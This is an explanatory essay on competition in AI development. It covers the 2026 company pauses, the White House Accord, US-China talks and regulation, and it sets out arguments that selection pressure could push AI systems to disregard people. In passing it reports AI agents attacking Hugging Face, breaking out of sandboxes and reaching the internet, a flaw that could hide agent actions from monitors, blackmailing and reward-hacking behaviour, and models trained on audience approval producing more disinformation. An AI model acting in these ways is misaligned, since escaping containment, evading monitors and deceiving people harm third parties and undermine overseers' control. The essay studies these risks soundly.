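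Before the summer, both companies had gaps in their supervision that they closed only after something went wrong. OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It also admitted that by spring its system for checking training tasks was "under strain", and that staff sometimes dismissed warnings that turned out to be correct. When it examined all the tasks during the April freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

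These admissions are good evidence that development was moving faster than safety work. They are weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because neither company blamed its rivals. A company with no competitors might also have hurried, to earn money sooner or because its researchers were eager to see what came next.

The companies also had reasons to pause that had little to do with a takeover. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and attacks like these can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A hidden fault in a model's goals creates none of this pressure until the model acts on it. The pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to public embarrassment than of how they would respond to a danger only their own researchers could see. Anthropic's decision to discard three days of training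 is closer to the second case, but three days is a small loss.

The companies seem to have used the time well. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its pauses to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems. In OpenAI's imitation of the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI ran this test itself and based it on an incident it already knew about, and the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version.

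During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

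### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's position doesn't show that rivals gained much from the pauses. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run, and claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI later said that another model, in training since 28 August, was already performing better than anything it had tested before.

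Part of the explanation may be that its closest rival had slowed down too. Anthropic's August pause overlapped with OpenAI's restrictions, so neither company had several weeks of uninterrupted progress while the other stood still. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Google, xAI or Chinese developers caught up, because they would need to know how far behind those developers would have been without the slowdowns.

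The pauses were also short. In Gan's main scenario, the race lasts 18 months, and a two-week pause is less than 3 per cent of that. A company can pause that long without losing its place, so the pauses don't show that it would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead.

Some of the burdens will last longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for research. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. Competition puts precautions like these at risk because a company has to keep devoting staff and computing power to them after public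 attention has moved elsewhere.

### Calls for a common pace

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed in its own decisions, and pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more of this coordination but did not oblige anyone to slow down. At the end of August, Anthropic itself backed "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The mechanism would have to be lawful because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, and verifiable because each company would otherwise suspect the others of cheating.

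In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call to slow down and promised to match that commitment. According to ETV Bharat, however, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

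Evaluators are the easiest part of Amodei's plan for one company to adopt alone, and METR and Redwood's review suggests that they can find weaknesses the company has missed. But evaluators don't stop a rival from going faster. The other two parts of the plan would, but no company can carry them out by itself. A promise to match a competitor's evaluators is also much easier to keep than a promise to match its speed.

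### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- Technical controls during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and access to other systems.
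- A team inside the company that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor that makes an independent assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

No government body enforces the Accord, and each company's own board has the power to demand changes. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

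The companies have since agreed to some dates. After they met with officials on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by that January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

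The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the Accord doesn't limit how fast anyone can develop AI. It could still help indirectly. Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safeguards only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, and independent audits could provide that evidence if companies shared the results. But the Accord has only six signatories, and one careless developer outside the group would release Anthropic from that promise.

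Other parts of the American government have more power over individual companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI developers for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. If a company publicly promised an audit and never carried it out, the FTC might be able to treat the promise as deceptive. In June, the president had ordered a voluntary system that would let the government examine advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord, by contrast, as a move towards lighter regulation. In October, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

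### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement among American companies can't remove the worry that China would continue without them. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives more detail from a speech on 10 November by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. He wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He did not describe any limit on the pace of development, or any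 body that could punish either side for breaking its commitments.

A warning channel can still reduce the risk that an accident during a race leads to retaliation. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network by mistake, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an early warning would make the Chinese government less likely to think the attack was deliberate and respond in kind. Shared testing methods could also help each side judge whether the other is being careful. But each government would probably keep its most advanced military work secret.

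### Laws in Europe and the American states

According to Anthropic, laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish their methods for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will be able to enforce a similar law, the RAISE Act, once it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't comply. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply.

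These laws change the incentives slightly. A developer in a close race can't save time by skipping the published framework altogether, because its competitors in the same market must also publish one. Disclosure also lets companies see what precautions their rivals claim to take. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can observe each other.

But a company still has a great deal of freedom to decide what its legally required framework contains, and its strongest promises may be elsewhere. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for legal requirements and kept practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. The promises that matter most in a race, about when to pause and what to do if a rival is careless, are in the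 voluntary policies. Both companies have rewritten these policies, and Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026.

### The case against slowing down

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, think that races of this kind are local and that governments can regulate them. In their view, companies may cut corners in a particular industry, such as driverless cars or medical software, but the harm is mostly visible and limited. Regulators who know the industry can punish those companies, as they do makers of unsafe food or aircraft, without controlling the pace of AI as a whole.

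The events of 2026 partly support them. The attack on Hugging Face came to light within days, the companies involved changed their practices within weeks, and no one permanently lost control of anything. But the attack is also a problem for their view, because an industry regulator would have had no product to inspect beforehand. OpenAI's agents were taking a test and belonged to no particular industry, and they harmed a company that had bought nothing from OpenAI. The larger disagreement is about whether future damage will be repairable, as it must be for regulating after the damage to work.

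Some officials think slowing down is the greater danger. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A serious argument for this view is that if a rival country is going to build the same systems with weaker safeguards, a pause at home may leave people facing the same danger with less influence over it. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it dropped its pledge, but unlike these officials, it wants regulation.

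The argument against slowing down because of China doesn't hold if China would slow down in return. It also doesn't count against short pauses, since OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for weeks and soon afterwards still claimed to have the best model in the world. The argument is stronger against a long halt by one country alone.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, worries instead that large companies will use safety concerns to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, giving themselves a protective "moat". Monitoring that adds a fifth to computing costs would be harder for a start-up to bear than for OpenAI. Anthropic, which has called for regulation, recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, but rules written on the advice of the largest companies would still deserve this suspicion. Ferguson's worry also conflicts with several models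 of the race. In Gan's model, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', more developers mean more danger, so a rule that kept newcomers out could make the race safer while leaving customers with fewer choices and a few companies with more power.

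## How competition among AI systems could push human interests aside

Even if every developer had plenty of time for safety work, customers would still choose among their systems. A system whose concern for people makes it slower, more expensive or less willing to follow orders may lose customers to one without that concern. After many such choices, the AI systems in use could disregard human interests even though none had seized power and no developer had intended this.

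### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve much as animals do. He relies on three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

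None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to ideas, products or software. Hendrycks expects selection to make AI systems selfish, by which he means that they behave in ways that spread their own design at the expense of others. They can do this without selfish intentions, just as a cuckoo can lay its eggs in another bird's nest without wishing that bird harm.

Hendrycks imagines companies giving similar AI agents different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law. It may seldom do so, but when a crime would be profitable and nobody would notice, it earns more, and other companies copy it. Hendrycks thinks selection will also favour systems that are hard to switch off. If a company can easily remove one agent but has built its daily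 operations around another, the second is more likely to survive.

Agents with loose limits can displace strict ones even if their advantage is small. Suppose they start as 1 per cent of all agents and spread 10 per cent faster than the strict ones in each generation. They will make up half of all agents after about 48 generations and 99 per cent after about 96. That many generations would take a long time for animals, but developers can release several versions of an AI system in a year.

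### Whether the conditions hold when people choose

Variation exists because companies adapt AI models to different tasks and give them different instructions. AI models also retain traits between versions, but more loosely than animals do between generations. Hendrycks points out that developers reuse designs and training data even when they train a model from scratch. But developers can also deliberately remove a trait between versions, as Anthropic did with blackmailing behavior.

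Differential fitness is the condition that matters most. Some AI systems win more users than others, but we can't infer from this which traits help them win. If customers and courts punished agents with loose limits enough to make them spread 5 per cent more slowly than strict ones, the loose agents' share would fall from 1 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the same 48 generations.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things. But he thinks domestication is a better comparison, and he examined Hendrycks's argument in a paper with Simon Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*. He argues in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could select AI systems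 for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive race.

But breeders can reward the wrong behaviour, as developers did with the tomato agent. Hendrycks tells of a dog that received steaks for rescuing children from the Seine and turned out to be pushing them in. A dog owner can at least see when a dog bites, but a customer may never discover that an AI system's confident answer was false, so a system that only appears useful can spread as fast as one that is useful. The comparison with domestication therefore works well only for faults that buyers can see.

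Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. People could inspect the rules that the chess program Deep Blue followed in 1997. Later programs taught themselves to play much better, but their methods were far harder to understand, and developers accepted this. The example shows that developers will give up a useful safety property for better performance. It is weaker evidence that they will give up an AI's concern for people, because Deep Blue never had any.

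### Institutions that depend on human work

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with what AI systems will be like, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen to the institutions that use them. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human labour.

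In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI did the work instead, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make things for people who had relied on wages.

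Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which needs less from its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief however much it harmed people.

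Competition makes it hard for any one company or government to keep people in charge of decisions. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a government that keeps human officials and officers may fear falling behind neighbouring countries. Kulveit and colleagues think human interests could be pushed aside in this way without any AI system seeking power, and even if each one did exactly what its user asked.

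Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need. Suppose a household's income doubles from $2,000 to $4,000 a month, but companies running AI systems bid up the price of land and energy so much that its food, heating and housing costs rise from $1,000 to $5,000. The household can no longer afford what it needs, even though nobody has attacked it or taken anything from it.

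Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to give everyone an income would shift the problem elsewhere, because people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

### Who would lose power

Critics have asked why even the people who own the AI systems would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that if human work became worthless and AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. Most people might still lose their influence, but to a small group of owners and officials. The post's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

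A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* also thought power was more likely to end up with a few people than to be lost by everyone, if certain assumptions about the future held. A co-author of the paper replied that the assumption about AI rights would probably fail first. If AIs could own property and keep what they earned, their income would not have to return to any human. Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, recommend such rights to make conflict less likely, but the same rights could also make gradual disempowerment more likely. The commenter remained doubtful, and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician would win votes by promising to stop building gold statues to AI gods while people starved.

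Critics also doubt that people would let this happen if they had AI advisers that told them the truth. The leaders of a few companies and countries could learn what competition was leading to and agree to stop. But people don't always want to hear the truth. Another commenter wrote that an AI could faithfully respect its user's wish not to question a cherished belief, even if the user became miserable or died as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* extends this idea to a scenario in which most customers prefer flattering AIs that play down the danger, and companies stop selling truthful ones. The post describes the scenario as coherent but not a large threat, partly because employees at AI companies would want truthful systems for themselves.

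Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their position deteriorating, and expect it to get worse, may organise early against the change. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, if many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, their opposition could prevent it.

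This is a good reason to doubt that society would slide smoothly towards disaster, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. Opposition would therefore be most effective while companies and governments still relied on human workers. Jedlička does not expect a calm transition either, and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

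### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for approval makes language models less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote competing versions from the same source material, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

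The table gives the results of the second method. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
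| Llama, sales | 55.9% | misleading product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Nobody had rewarded the models for lying, and they had instructions to stay truthful.

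The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, means that about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation. Training barely improved Qwen's sales pitches, and about four more pitches in 1,024 contained misleading claims. Llama's social media posts are a counterexample, because they became more popular while spreading less disinformation, although they encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

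GPT-4o-mini played all the audience members, and its choices may differ from those of real people. El and Zou ran the experiments again with an audience described by age, income and education instead of by short biographies. The trained models still won more often, but the link between winning and dishonesty depended on the audience. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misleading sales claims rose by 18 per cent and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent, but disinformation in the election task did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent.

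El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to humans. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received the products, so they couldn't discover that a watch case wasn't silicone, for example, and then return it, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check claims and punish false ones, which might reduce the problem.

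### When rivalry makes sparing people expensive

The AI systems in these experiments competed for human approval. More powerful systems might compete with each other for land, energy and military strength, and people would have much less influence over which systems won.

Greenblatt estimates that an AI with no rivals could preserve Earth using less than a billionth of its resources. An AI with a rival might have to give up far more. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually fight for everything. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If one of them delays its growth for a month to keep Earth habitable, it will be half as strong as the other, and its chance of winning will fall from 1/2 to 1/3. On average, it loses a sixth of everything at stake, which is more than a hundred million times Greenblatt's figure.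 Even an AI that cared enough about people to use a thousandth of its resources on them would refuse to delay.

If both AIs delayed for a month, they would remain equally strong, and each would lose only a month. An agreement to do this would make sparing people cheap again. It would work only under certain conditions:

- At least one of the AIs must want people to survive. If the other is indifferent, the first can pay it slightly more than the delay costs it, which is still very little.
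- Each must be able to catch the other cheating within days, because an AI that secretly grew for a month would double its strength.
- Any other AI strong enough to overtake them must join the agreement or be unable to exploit the delay.

The second condition may be the hardest to meet. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes two countries whose AIs are trying to make a deal. To be sure the other would keep the deal, each AI would have to inspect all the code and data that went into the other. Neither country would allow this, because the inspecting AI, which is also unverified, might pass on what it learned. Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic about AIs' ability to trust one another.

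Trust between AIs would not necessarily extend to people. Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with each other because each has something to offer, and to leave people out once they have little to give in return. For example, two AIs that are indifferent to people could avoid a war by agreeing to divide the Earth between them.

### Selecting for reliability instead

As long as people choose which AI systems to use, they can give an advantage to systems that show concern for people. One of Hendrycks's own examples is the web browser, which he describes as evolving under competition. He notes that people stopped using Internet Explorer after it became known as slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack. Users could see those faults and switch to another browser. Similarly, Tsoy's travel agencies invest in safety because mistakes lose them business.

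Courts and regulators can punish faults that individual buyers would miss. El and Zou point out that a false claim about a product's material could break American consumer protection law. Suppose such a claim adds $10 to the profit on each sale, and the fine is $500. If investigators catch 1 per cent of false claims, the expected fine is $5, and lying is profitable. If they catch 3 per cent, the expected fine is $15, and an honest sales agent earns more. But an agent that learned to hide the evidence could push the detection rate below 2 per cent, making lying profitable again. Penalties therefore favour honest systems only if investigators get better at finding violations as fast as AI systems get better at hiding them.

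Companies that supply AI models can also block some kinds of competition for all their customers. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no similar barrier to training models for sales or for attention on social media, where a company can profit from misleading people without appearing to threaten democracy.

All these pressures depend on people having power of their own. Customers can reject a bad system only if they have money to spend on a better one, and regulators will protect the public only if governments still have a reason to listen to it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, both conditions become less likely to hold as AI replaces human work, so people would need to establish strong incentives for reliability before that happens.
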